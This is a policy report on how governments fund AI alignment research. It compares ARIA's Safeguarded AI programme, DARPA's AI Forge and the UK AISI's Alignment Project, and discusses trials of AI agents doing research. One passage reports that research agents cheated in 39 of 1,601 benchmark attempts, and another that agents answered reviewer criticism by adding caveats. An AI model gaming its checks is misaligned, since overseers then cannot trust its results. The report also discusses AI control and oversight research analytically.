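In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research without such a score. They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished conference papers, one of them about how to control the personas that language models adopt. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and processors for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds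 of experiments, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Neither agent spent half of its $3,000, so more money would not have helped. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers kept pointing out serious weaknesses, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing the research. The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol, in different software, failed in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, so this result could soon be out of date.

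Claude Opus 4.8 did the work in both of the main experiments, so the difference between the tasks is the most likely explanation for the different results. Funders can already buy a lot of research on faults that a benchmark measures well by paying for compute. A funder could pay for about 1,000 of the 48-hour runs with $1 million, again excluding the cost of processors, but Chen and colleagues had only ten faults to give the agents. People would first have to build and check many more benchmarks. They would also have to watch for cheating, which Chen and colleagues found in 39 of 1,601 attempts.

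Research that is hard to check could also lead developers to deploy a system with false confidence that it is aligned. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The two rejected papers were at least visibly bad, but reviewing them properly still required researchers who had spent months on the same questions. A funder that ordered hundreds of such papers would run out of reviewers long before it ran out of compute.

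### A budget that grows in steps

An official with £120 million could spread it over three annual rounds of £30 million, £40 million and £50 million, which would fund roughly 265 projects at £450,000 each. The signs below are matters of judgment, and a funder should adjust them to fit its own records.

| Round | Projects | Go ahead if | Hold back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30m | 67 | Reviewers still want to fund most of the 41 projects that just missed out | Those projects look weak on a second reading |
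| £40m | 89 | About 90 proposals meet the earlier standard, each with a supervisor who has time for it | The same few people supervise many projects, or decisions are getting slower |
| £50m | 111 | Other groups are using early results, and new grantees' work has moved toward alignment | Grantees leave money unspent, or salaries rise without better applicants |

Standards can slip without anyone deciding to lower them. To guard against this, the funder could mix a few proposals from earlier rounds in with the new ones, without telling reviewers which are which. For grantees from other fields, the funder can compare their new papers with their old ones, much as Myers did, to see whether their research changed or only how they describe it.

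If the signs are bad, the next round should stay the same size. Cutting it would repeat the NIH's mistake on a smaller scale, because the people who joined in the last round would be looking for money just as the funding shrank. The official should also know before the £50 million round whether there will be a fourth round. If the government can't promise one, it would be better to limit the third round to £40 million and keep the other £10 million as bridge funding for the best projects.

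The strongest objection is that this approach is too slow. Freeman and Van Reenen's model gives no extra weight to early results, and someone who expects AI systems to outgrow human oversight within a few years should accept considerable waste to get the research in time. That is a reason to run a round every six months instead of every year, with the same checks, and to spend early on benchmarks and on compute for work on the faults they measure, since this depends less on scarce supervisors. It isn't a good reason to fund 267 projects at once, because hurried projects without competent supervision may not produce the research in time either.

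## Running a program led by one manager

A government that hires a program manager gives one person decisions that other funders split among officials, reviewers and researchers. ARIA calls these people programme directors and appoints them for three years, with a possible two more, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). The procedure is roughly the same wherever agencies use the ARPA model:

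1. The agency hires a manager from the field for a fixed term.
2. The manager writes a thesis, a document that sets out what the program would make possible, why nobody else is doing it and which doubtful claims it depends on. Critics attack the thesis before any large sum goes out. DARPA's managers, for example, have to explain how anyone will check progress halfway and at the end.
3. The manager divides the program into technical areas, each with its own call for proposals, and fixes the dates on which one area hands work to another.
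4. Outside reviewers give advice on the proposals, and the manager picks the teams.
5. Each team agrees on milestones with the manager before work starts. ARIA also asks for short progress and cost reports every quarter.
6. The manager moves money toward what is working and ends what isn't.
7. The program stops on a date set in advance, and somebody else takes over whatever is worth keeping.

The case for the model depends on how well managers pick teams and decide which work to end.

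### Overruling the reviewers

The best evidence on how managers pick teams comes from ARPA-E, the American agency that applies the model to energy research. Outside reviewers score the proposals there, but program directors don't have to follow the scores. In a 2018 working paper, *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney compared the scores with the directors' choices. Directors tended to favor proposals that the reviewers disagreed about, especially if at least one reviewer thought highly of them. The projects that directors had promoted over higher-scored ones did about as well as the other funded projects on early results such as publications and patents.

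An average score hides this kind of disagreement. A proposal with scores of 5, 5 and 1 averages 3.7 and loses to one with three 4s. In a field without an agreed paradigm, the 1 may come from a reviewer who belongs to a rival school, so a manager who can ignore that score has an advantage over a panel that averages.

The results support the directors less than they seem to. Papers and patents in the first few years are a poor measure of whether a project changed its field, and nobody knows how the rejected proposals would have done. Equal performance could also mean that scores are poor predictors among proposals that are all fairly good, in which case a lottery might have done as well as the directors. Still, the study suggests that overruling reviewers does not have to lower quality, at least when the directors are experts.

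### ARIA's original thesis

Safeguarded AI is the largest test of the model in this area, with £59 million. Its first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had spent years working out how mathematics could make AI reliable. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, started from the limits of testing. If a model answers 3,000 test prompts without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.1% of similar prompts. That says very little about a prompt unlike any in the test, or about a user who connects several copies of the model. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covers every starting condition C in an infinite family I of plausible ones:

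for every C in I: P(harm | C) ≤ p

He proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets another AI system act only within agreed limits. To build one for a power grid, engineers and AI models would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as harm. They would then train a controller that is easy to verify, and AI would search for a proof that the controller keeps the probability of harm below a threshold p. A small program that people already trust would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it.

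Dalrymple organized the technical areas around three objections that he expected from other researchers:

| Technical area | Objection | Planned reply |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding (TA1) | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | Build a tool that experts without mathematical training can use to model their own systems |
| Machine learning (TA2) | Training an AI system to meet such a specification would not be competitive | Train a controller, in simulation, that is both safer and better than uncertified ones |
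| Applications (TA3) | Nobody would use it, because ordinary AI would win the market | Get one organization to run a safeguarded system in production |

The objection about specification is the hardest to answer. A proof applies only to the model, so if the grid model leaves out ice storms, the guarantee doesn't cover them. Dalrymple replied that people should build a general language in which AI assistants help experts add detail, rather than try to write down every kind of hazard by hand. Teams of people would then audit the result. That leaves the auditors to catch omissions, and they can still miss the ice storms. ARIA later acknowledged the same problem in software, where it pays a separate team to attack verified systems because a specification may be incomplete.

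Dalrymple changed the program in response to feedback on the thesis, which was published for comment in February 2024, but he kept his central bet. He moved the first applications call earlier so that users' needs could shape the tools. He also widened the machine-learning area to include methods whose estimates become correct only in the limit, which is a weaker guarantee than a proven bound.

That bet was partly about international politics. Dalrymple used a simple game-theory model to argue that rival countries and companies would agree to use superhuman AI only inside such safeguards if the research would take less than 15 years and safeguarded systems would earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could. He estimated that people at the time expected 30 years and 3%, and thought a successful program could change those figures to 13 years and 6%. Cooperation would then become a "stag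 hunt", a game in which each side does best by cooperating as long as it expects the others to. These figures were guesses, and the argument also assumed that the most dangerous systems would stay restricted for a while.

### Cancelling the £18 million search

ARIA planned to give one new non-profit in Britain £18 million over two years to run the whole machine-learning area from a secure facility. It first asked for expressions of interest. In 2025 it paid a handful of teams to write full proposals over 3.5 months, and on 25 June it opened the final call to everyone, with a deadline of 1 October.

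Dalrymple describes what happened next in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that developers would soon produce many of the capabilities he wanted to fund, and that he would more likely than not pick no team. He mentioned this to Nora Ammann, then the program's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer, who replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realized that he could. The chief executive agreed on a call, so four people made the decision. ARIA published the interview on 28 November, but they made the decision shortly before applications closed, so probably in September.

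Stopping can make sense even if the applicants are good. Suppose the work would be worth £60 million if nobody else did it, and a team has a 50% chance of success. Its expected value is £30 million, which easily justifies £18 million. If there is also an 80% chance that commercial developers will produce the same thing anyway, the expected value falls to £6 million. (These figures are only an illustration.)

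But this argument covers only part of what ARIA had asked for. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA's call for proposals, allowed applicants up to 10 pages for technical questions and up to 40 for questions about the organization, such as how its board would protect its mission. ARIA wanted the new body to set an example in governance and security, which faster commercial progress does not provide. Dalrymple expected to fund nobody, and that may have settled the matter, but his published account deals only with the technical questions.

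ARIA made the other large change a few months later, when it dropped the second phase of the applications area, a planned call for "cyber-physical" uses, meaning software that controls physical systems. The nine first-phase teams, described in the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), could finish their projects, and a few might get extensions. ARIA's program overview, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the area was meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general chat interface, and that ARIA dropped the phase because rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

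### What the cancellation cost

Teams had 14 weeks to write a proposal of 30 to 50 pages. They also needed evidence that other funders would add at least £3.6 million if ARIA chose them, and ideally letters from people who had agreed to join. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* gives a budget of £1 million for the teams it paid to prepare, and the other teams worked at their own expense. If two people earning £100,000 a year each worked full-time on a proposal for the 14 weeks, their time cost the team about £54,000. Ten such teams would have spent £540,000, or 3% of the award.

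That is cheap compared with spending £18 million on work that others will do anyway. The loss of trust is harder to measure. A founder who turned down a job, or who used up a favor to get a pledge from a donor, may not apply next time. Stopping before the deadline at least spared the applicants a review that was likely to reject them all. However, the evidence that changed Dalrymple's mind had built up over a year, so ARIA could probably have paused before it opened the final call in June. It could also have promised to pay for complete proposals if it cancelled. Ten payments of £50,000 would cost less than 3% of the award, and applicants would take less risk.

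The cancellation also left nobody to approve the requirements for the tools or maintain their code. Under the original schedule, the new non-profit would have approved the requirements by May 2026 and taken over maintenance in August or September 2027. The applications teams lost the second phase they had been competing to enter, in which ARIA would have picked two to four areas and paid for full products or pilots. One team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built models of their processes. Teams that do not get an extension will have to find other funding to put such work into use.

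### Two readings of the pivot

On a favorable reading, the ARPA model worked as intended. The manager noticed that circumstances had changed, said so, and freed almost a third of the budget within days or weeks. A grant panel would probably have finished the competition, and might have felt obliged to choose a winner. Later evidence supports part of his forecast. On a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, ordinary commercial and open AI models wrote code and proved it correct for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but for only 27% in Lean, a more general proof system. The benchmark covers software, so it is much weaker evidence of whether AI models can write a reliable mathematical model of a power grid.

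On an unfavorable reading, the program was one person's bet, and it lasted about 19 months. Dalrymple had assumed that useful AI for this work would need a special team to build it, and he committed £18 million to that assumption in a single award. The funder had no second approach to compare it with. Dalrymple was also the person who judged that his assumption had failed. This happened to work out well because he was willing to change his mind, but another manager might have defended the plan for two more years.

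The correction looks sound, but the original bet looks too concentrated. ARIA could have kept more options open by first awarding £4 million for six months and then deciding about the rest.

A manager who can change a program's methods can also change its subject, and an agency with an alignment budget has to decide beforehand whether to allow that. By January 2026 Dalrymple doubted that the science of making advanced AI reliable would arrive in time, and he thought the next best thing was to limit the damage, according to a Guardian interview reported in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*. The program then moved toward securing software that AI-equipped attackers might target. This may well be a better use of the money, and the tools could also help people check the work of AI agents. But it is mostly security research, so a government that had counted the £59 million toward alignment should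 now count much less of it.

### A new manager and a second thesis

Dalrymple handed the program to Ammann in spring 2026, after almost three years, and stayed on as a technical advisor. ARIA presents the change as part of the program's design. Existing contracts for the tools kept their funding and objectives. Ammann had worked on the program since before it began and had helped run it, so she already knew the teams and the reasons for earlier decisions.

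In May she published a new thesis. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, confirms that the £18 million went to the tools and drops the hope of a timely international agreement on gatekeepers. Her starting point is that AI agents now write software much faster than anyone can check it. The program therefore aims to make formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a written specification, fast and cheap enough for general use. Its tooling area has four parts:

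- theory, to describe more kinds of systems mathematically;
- infrastructure, so that many AI agents can work on the same large proof;
- ways for people to direct and audit that work;
- research on who sets the specifications and who should trust the proofs.

As with RSA's factoring prize, the method relies on answers that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, to show that a controller keeps a power grid stable, it is enough to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that always falls as the grid moves back toward its normal state. Writing one by hand may be hopeless for a complicated system, but an AI model can propose one and a small program can check that it works.

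Ammann acknowledges that she doesn't know how much AI agents will help, how reliable they will stay as they become more capable, or who will maintain the tools after the program ends in December 2027. The public money will also add little if AI developers and security companies soon verify important software for their own reasons, which is the same concern that ended the machine-learning area. Her best answer is probably that the most valuable software to verify, such as shared open-source code, has many users but no obvious buyer for the verification.

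### Eight-week sprints

ARIA's May 2026 cybersecurity call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), was structured very differently from the search ARIA cancelled. Proposals could be at most five pages, applications closed on 1 July, and projects were due to start on 1 September. ARIA planned to pay three to six "blue teams" £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and one "red team" to attack it.

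The work runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, then the red team, which has been able to watch the work, spends a week trying to break it. In the last week, the blue team studies the attacks and proposes its next target, which ARIA's staff must approve. A team running from September 2026 to November 2027 gets about eight cycles, which gives the manager about as many chances to change its direction. Under the old plan, the non-profit would have received one large award and reported on milestones for two years.

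The short cycles are useful because AI capabilities change within months. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. If AI makes such work many times faster during the program, a target that was ambitious in September could be trivial by spring. But a team with a new target every eight weeks may avoid problems that need a year of thought. This matters less for work on software components than it would for work on the theory of overseeing more capable systems.

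ARIA chose eight projects and committed £22 million. The projects' targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA also kept the blue-team call open, with quarterly reviews, though it warns in its funding notice, *Safeguarded AI*, that it may pause the call or make no awards in a given cycle. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gave 31 October 2026 as the next deadline. A team that joins in February 2027 would have time for only about five cycles.

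ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed 22 funded theory projects in June 2026. By September, ARIA's *Funded projects* had marked at least seven of them as closed, without distinguishing finished projects from stopped ones. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the manager used the power to end work early. This is a serious omission in a public test of the ARPA model, and ARIA could easily fix it by labelling each closed project as finished or stopped.

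### How these programs fail

A wrong thesis does the most damage because every technical area depends on it. The manager should write down at the start which forecasts the program relies on and what evidence would overturn them. For example, Dalrymple could have written that he would stop the machine-learning area if ordinary models passed a given score on a verification benchmark. Someone other than the manager should check these conditions before each large funding call. The check could take a day, and changing the plan would then depend less on one person's willingness to admit a mistake.

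Favoritism is harder to detect in alignment than in a large science because the field is so small that a good manager will already know many of the applicants and may have worked with some of them. ARIA requires directors and reviewers to step aside from decisions that involve a real or perceived conflict of interest, but a shared outlook is harder to identify than a former employer. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive, once ran the DARPA program that both Dalrymple and Ammann cite as proof that verified software can withstand attack. Her experience is valuable, but because of it, a skeptical review of the turn to cybersecurity should come from outside ARIA. Conflicts can arise higher up as well. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, resigned in September 2026 after a member of Parliament raised concerns about his new job at Anthropic, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns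 as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Nothing suggests that this affected Safeguarded AI. An agency can limit the problem by publishing a short reason for each award, especially when the manager has overruled the reviewers.

Programs can also lose direction when a manager leaves. Safeguarded AI began in mid-2024 and will run for about three and a half years, but a normal term at ARIA is three years, including the time spent writing the thesis. Most managers of a program this long will leave before it ends unless their term is extended. The successor may not believe in the original thesis, and teams may spend months waiting to learn whether their work still matters. ARIA avoided most of this because Ammann had been there from the start. A government that copies the model should hire the manager and deputy together, and choose a deputy who could take over.

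## Paying universities to work on a government list of problems

A government that can't find a manager it trusts with a whole program can write down the problems itself and let a committee choose the teams. The United States does this in AI Forge. The program stems from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told DARPA to lead work on interpretability (explaining why a model behaves as it does), control, and adversarial robustness (keeping a system reliable under deliberate attack). DARPA's partners are the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US standards agency, NIST.

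AI Forge has a modest budget. *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a government release reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, puts it at $40 million but doesn't give the number of years. At the first cycle's maximum of $1.5 million per project, that would fund about 26 projects if none of it went to administration or compute.

### Who wrote the list

In January 2026 DARPA brought together eight frontier AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, and other officials. They agreed on 15 challenges, five on each of three topics. Neither DARPA nor NSF mentions university researchers among the participants, although universities are supposed to do the work.

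This has some advantages, because companies see new kinds of failure first and officials know which results they would use. But both groups want to deploy AI, and DARPA designed the program around that. According to its program page, the hypothesis is that the research can help industry and federal agencies adopt AI innovations faster. A method can do that without adding much to what we know about overseeing more capable systems.

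The first list still covers a good deal of alignment research. One challenge, under interpretability, is how to evaluate AI systems that do science better than human experts. This is a form of the oversight problem, and DARPA suggests working on it with scalable oversight and automated judges, along with tests of whether the judges are reliable. In other parts of the list, DARPA treats as settled some questions that researchers might want to argue about. In the challenge on systems that keep learning after deployment, it takes the position that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks". A researcher who suspects that such systems can't be overseen safely would find it hard to propose testing that under this challenge.

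DARPA planned to revise the list every six months. The second version, on GovSignals' website by November 2026, has nine challenges:

| Area | First list (15) | Second list (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Five, including automated explanations and tracing what an agent did | Two: predicting failures early and establishing their causes |
| Control | Five, from steering models to tracking where their components came from | Three: limits on agents, steering as goals change, and AI systems that do research by themselves |
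| Adversarial robustness | Five, including poisoned training data and systems that keep learning | Two: resisting adversaries that adapt, and recovering from an attack |
| Assurance | Not a separate area | Two: checking scientific results that exceed human expertise, and justifying trust in a system over time |

The new list looks closer to alignment. Robustness against attackers, which is mostly security research, fell from a third of the challenges to two out of nine. AI systems that do research by themselves, which in June were only an example under another challenge, now have a challenge of their own. The challenge on evaluating AI science moved from interpretability, where it never fitted well, to the new assurance area.

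Frequent revision also creates problems for applicants. Automated explanation and the tracking of components no longer have their own headings, so a team that had spent the summer on either topic would have to fit its idea under another heading. A 12-month project will usually run through two revisions of the list.

### From abstract to award

Riverside Research, the non-profit that administers the program, sends the call to universities that have joined the AI Forge forum. A university answers with an abstract of up to five pages on one challenge. The Governing Council picks some of the teams to present at a Pitch Day, then chooses the winners. Riverside then negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. After 12 months the team demonstrates its results to the council. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, including US Cyber Command and the Navy, but its account of the process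 leaves out who sits on the council.

In the first cycle, each university could submit only one abstract. This limit keeps the council's work manageable (129 institutions had joined by August, against 800 applications to Britain's Alignment Project) and stops a few famous departments from taking all the funding. It also means that university administrators, who have to sign a letter of endorsement, make the first selection. If a university has ten possible proposals, the selection formula implies that picking the best-scored one gains 0.77σ over a random choice when the selector's accuracy is 0.5, but only 0.31σ when it is 0.2. The council can't correct a bad choice, because it never sees the other nine proposals.

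A university research office is a generalist, so its accuracy on alignment is probably nearer the lower figure. University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* (2026) shows how one office prepared for an earlier stage, when DARPA asked each university for a single statement of its capabilities. Researchers had 250 words to describe their achievements, and a coordination team decided what to include. This is a reasonable way to summarize a university's strengths but a poor way to find its best idea. Universities that don't coordinate at all do worse, because Riverside evaluates only the first valid abstract to arrive.

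Researchers can partly get around the rule by joining another university's abstract, which doesn't use up their own university's place. A co-investigator can appear on any number of abstracts. A strong second group at Berkeley could therefore still take part, though somebody elsewhere would have to lead.

The principal investigator and any co-investigators must be US citizens or permanent residents, and the principal investigator must spend at least 20% of their time on the project. A researcher on an H-1B work visa can be the technical lead but not a co-investigator, and every foreign participant needs separate approval before the pitch phase. These rules make sense for classified work, but they protect less here because AI Forge funds fundamental research and wants the results released under permissive open-source licenses. They also shrink an already small pool of alignment researchers.

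National laboratories may not take part at all. Only universities and military academies can lead a project, though a university may bring in partners if Riverside approves. Excluding non-profits from leading is a serious restriction in alignment, because many of the field's experienced researchers work at small non-profits and would have to find a professor willing to lead a project based on their idea.

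The rules on compute are more generous. Teams estimate what they need, and the program supplies models and processing power through the cloud. None of this counts toward the $1.5 million, and there is no fixed ceiling per project. This removes one of the main obstacles for university groups, but the cloud credits may not include access to a model's internal workings or training data. Several of the interpretability challenges depend on that access, so an official copying the program should get companies to agree to it before writing the list of problems.

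### No awards yet

The platform that runs the program for DARPA showed the first cycle as closed by late August 2026. GovSignals listed no active projects that month, and DARPA's program page named no winners in October. On 25 November the site still said that the next schedule "will be published on October 23rd".

Nobody can yet judge AI Forge by its research. Awards may have been under negotiation without public notice, and a few months' delay is ordinary for a new program, but the delay matters more here than it would in a five-year program. A university that wants to free a professor from teaching next term needs to know when the money might come, and DARPA asked universities in June whether they could sign a subcontract within 30 days.

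### Whether a year is long enough

The Pentagon already makes longer awards through its Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI). Teams get an average of about $7.5 million over five years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards*. That is about $1.5 million a year, the same as the most an AI Forge team could get in the first cycle.

One-year awards are awkward for universities. If hiring a postdoc takes four months, the project loses a third of that person's time, compared with 7% for a five-year award. Few good candidates will move for a one-year job, so most teams will use people they already have. That favors large groups with spare students over a mathematician who wants to start working on alignment. A team that must demonstrate something after 12 months also has a good reason to propose work it has half finished.

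Whether a year is long enough depends on the problem. In that time, a researcher can find the cause of a particular kind of misbehavior in an existing model, or build a first version of a test. Most theory about overseeing more capable systems takes longer, and a researcher could easily spend the whole year learning that the question was badly posed. DARPA describes much of its list as foundational, and one of the original challenges is to develop a general causal science of model behavior, which nobody will do in a year.

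Still, a five-year plan for AI research written in 2026 could be obsolete by 2028. Short awards let the government choose again every few months without cancelling anything, and a bad choice costs at most $1.5 million plus compute. By comparison, ARIA had committed £18 million to a single award. GovSignals expects a new call about every six months, and rejected teams can reapply with revised ideas. If DARPA issues calls that often, researchers have a reason to do good work on their first award, because they could win later ones.

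It is probably better to make the first year a trial. The US Department of Energy does something similar in its Genesis Mission, a program for using AI in science. UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million* describes nine-month grants in a first stage and three-year projects in a second. DARPA has also made much smaller awards at a pitch day on AI for biotechnology, giving between $100,000 and $300,000 each to 42 of the 77 teams that presented. Of the winners, 29 had never worked with the agency before.

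AI Forge could combine the two. Funding ten projects at the maximum amount would cost $15 million. The same money would pay for 20 one-year trials at $300,000 each, then three more years at $1 million a year for each of the best three. This would test twice as many ideas and give the best teams time to do foundational work. However, 17 of the 20 teams would stop after their one-year trial, and the council would have to pick the right three with little evidence.

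### What a council gains and loses

Although DARPA runs AI Forge, the program doesn't really use the ARPA model. It has a manager, Matthew Marge, but the council chooses the teams.

A council's decisions don't depend on one person's theory of the field, as Safeguarded AI's did, and the program can survive the departure of any member. A published list also helps outsiders apply. A security researcher who has never thought about alignment can find a suitable problem on it without first having to work out what the whole field needs. Anyone can also criticize the list and see whether the next version improves.

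But when eight companies and more than 15 agencies have to agree on a list of problems, they tend to choose ones that everybody already recognizes. Choosing teams has a similar weakness, because a council member who likes an odd proposal has to persuade the others, while a program manager can simply fund it.

Nobody clearly has the job of making the projects fit together, either. DARPA describes the original control challenges as parts of a single architecture, in which some tools limit what an AI agent can do and others detect when it goes wrong and correct it, but each university team works on one challenge. In DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the June request to universities, the agency expected "several" awards a year, so most of the 15 challenges would have gone without a project. Nine is more realistic. The published procedure also includes no decision point between the award and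 the final demonstration, so if two teams need each other's work halfway through, somebody at Riverside or DARPA would have to step in informally. Marge could do this, and a government copying the program should give its manager explicit authority to do so.

### Evidence from the Air Force

The best evidence on whether governments should specify the problems comes from the US Air Force's program for small businesses. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2021) studied a change in how the program ran its competitions. In conventional competitions, officials described a technology they wanted and firms bid to develop it. In the new "open" competitions, firms proposed whatever they thought the Air Force could use.

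The study compares firms that scored just above the cutoff for an award with firms that scored just below it. These firms should be about equally good, so later differences between them probably come from the award. Comparing all winners with all losers would exaggerate the effect of the money, because winners are usually better firms to begin with.

Winning an open competition made a firm more likely to raise venture capital and to get military contracts outside the small-business program. Winning a conventional competition, in which officials specified the technology, had little effect on either, but made the firm more likely to win further awards from the same program. The open competitions also attracted younger firms with less history of military work. The conventional ones seem to have left officials with regular contractors who were good at responding to specifications.

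The Air Force result should apply only partly to alignment. Venture capital and military sales are sensible measures of a start-up's success, but a proof about oversight will attract neither. The Air Force's firms also knew of commercial technology that officials had not heard of, whereas alignment researchers often know no more than officials about what will work. AI Forge's challenges are broad questions that let researchers choose the method, so they fall somewhere between the Air Force's two kinds of competition.

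The part about who applies seems more likely to hold. A list attracts people who recognize their own work in it, and over several cycles universities will learn to write abstracts that match its wording. A council can guard against this by reserving just one or two awards in each cycle for proposals that fit none of the challenges. If those projects keep turning out better than the ones that fit the list, the government should put more of its money into open grants.

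## Running an open call for researchers' own proposals

If AI Forge's Governing Council leaves a good question off its list, no university can win AI Forge funding to study it. An open call avoids this by letting researchers propose the problem as well as the method, but the funder must then compare hundreds of proposals that have little in common. The largest public example in alignment is the Alignment Project, which AISI opened in July 2025 with £15 million, or about $20 million. The year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the field's largest philanthropic funder spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight.

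### An agenda sorted by discipline

A project is in scope if it addresses how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt to, or how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. The first question is close to what Hubinger means by control. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* groups more detailed research questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so readers can go straight to their own field.

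A mathematician might turn to UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, which covers why a model that did well in training can act unsafely elsewhere, for example because its inputs have changed or someone specified the reward badly. Someone who builds tests for AI models would look at UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, which includes how to assess work that people lack the expertise, money or time to check. The agenda's best feature is probably that outsiders can find a problem that suits their training before they have learned the vocabulary of alignment.

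For *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the team deliberately chose areas that it thinks the AI safety community "currently underrates" (Hilton, 2025). AISI still welcomes proposals on other topics if they address one of the two main questions, and it points readers to the lists of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control.

The eligibility rules are much looser than AI Forge's. Researchers of any nationality can apply from universities, non-profits or companies, and a university can submit any number of different proposals. AISI may also match an independent researcher with an organization that can administer the grant.

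Some smaller rules work against the aim of attracting newcomers. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), grants don't cover training, because teams should already have the skills they need. An economist who needs three months to learn the field may have to do so unpaid. The recommended project length is 6 to 24 months, but only 4 to 6 months for projects that AISI pays for directly, which is very short for someone new to the field.

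### From 800 applications to 60 grants

More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI reduced them to 60 grants in two steps:

| Step | Who judges | Proposals | Share kept | Selection intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short expression of interest | AISI's research sponsors | 800 to 101 | 13% | 1.64 |
| Full proposal | Separate expert reviewers and a board | 101 to 60 | 59% | 0.65 |

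Most of the selection happened at the first step, when AISI's own researchers read short forms. AISI had planned to spend only about a week on this step. The independent reviewers then chose from the proposals those researchers had let through. A government copying this design should take more care in choosing the first readers than in choosing the final board.

Between the two steps, each shortlisted team worked for three or four weeks with a research sponsor, an AISI researcher who advised it on the proposal. They revised the methods, the budget and the theory of change, an account of how the results would lead to safer AI. This suits a field that is trying to recruit outsiders, who may have an excellent method but little idea of which results would matter. It doesn't take very much staff time either. If each team needed two days from a sponsor, all 101 would have needed about 200 working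 days, or most of one person's year.

However, proposals may drift toward the sponsor's own view of the field. AISI keeps sponsors off the final panel to prevent what it calls "advocacy bias". That makes the decision fairer, but it also means that the sponsor, who understands an unusual proposal best, can't defend it to the panel. AISI could let sponsors answer written questions from the panel without giving them a vote.

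Applicants who missed the shortlist got no individual feedback. Even a single line, such as "sound method, unclear why it matters for alignment", would teach newcomers something they can't easily learn elsewhere. At five minutes per line, writing to 700 teams would take about 58 hours.

### What the £27 million paid for

The fund grew after AISI had seen the applications. On 27 November 2025, Irving (2025) announced on social media that about 100 of them were very promising and that the project was £13 million to £17 million short. By February the coalition had added £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. This nearly doubled the original £15 million, which would have paid for about 33 projects at the average grant of £450,000. When an open call attracts more good proposals than it can fund, other funders can easily join because they don't have to find or review proposals themselves.

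The grants went to teams in eight countries. Three projects that the UK AI Security Institute picked out show how varied they are:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building "Scientist AI". One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to act as little as possible like an agent with goals of its own, and a separate part of the system tracks where information from the web came from and how far to trust it.
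- Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. They are studying how a system's behavior adapts to its users' preferences over time. They are also looking at what happens when designers choose what a system remembers and what it forgets, which no employer can do with a human worker.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. With today's methods it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on. If the new method works at a useful scale, developers might be able to steer training away from simple solutions that are misaligned.

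A single program manager would be unlikely to design all three, and a committee of companies and defense agencies would be unlikely to agree to list them. The three also have so little in common that a success in one would barely help the others. Funding such different work is reasonable when nobody knows which approach is right, but someone else will have to combine whatever works from the first round.

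### The missing second round

The UK government announced the grants in February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and promised a second round that summer. By August the UK AI Security Institute had closed applications and said it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason on the project's website.

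This does more damage than a missed date. As Maurer and Scotchmer argued, grants motivate researchers partly through the prospect of the next grant, and AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for future rounds. A mathematician who spent the spring revising one now has nowhere obvious to send it. The 41 teams that made the shortlist but got no grant are in a similar position, even though AISI's staff had already spent weeks helping them.

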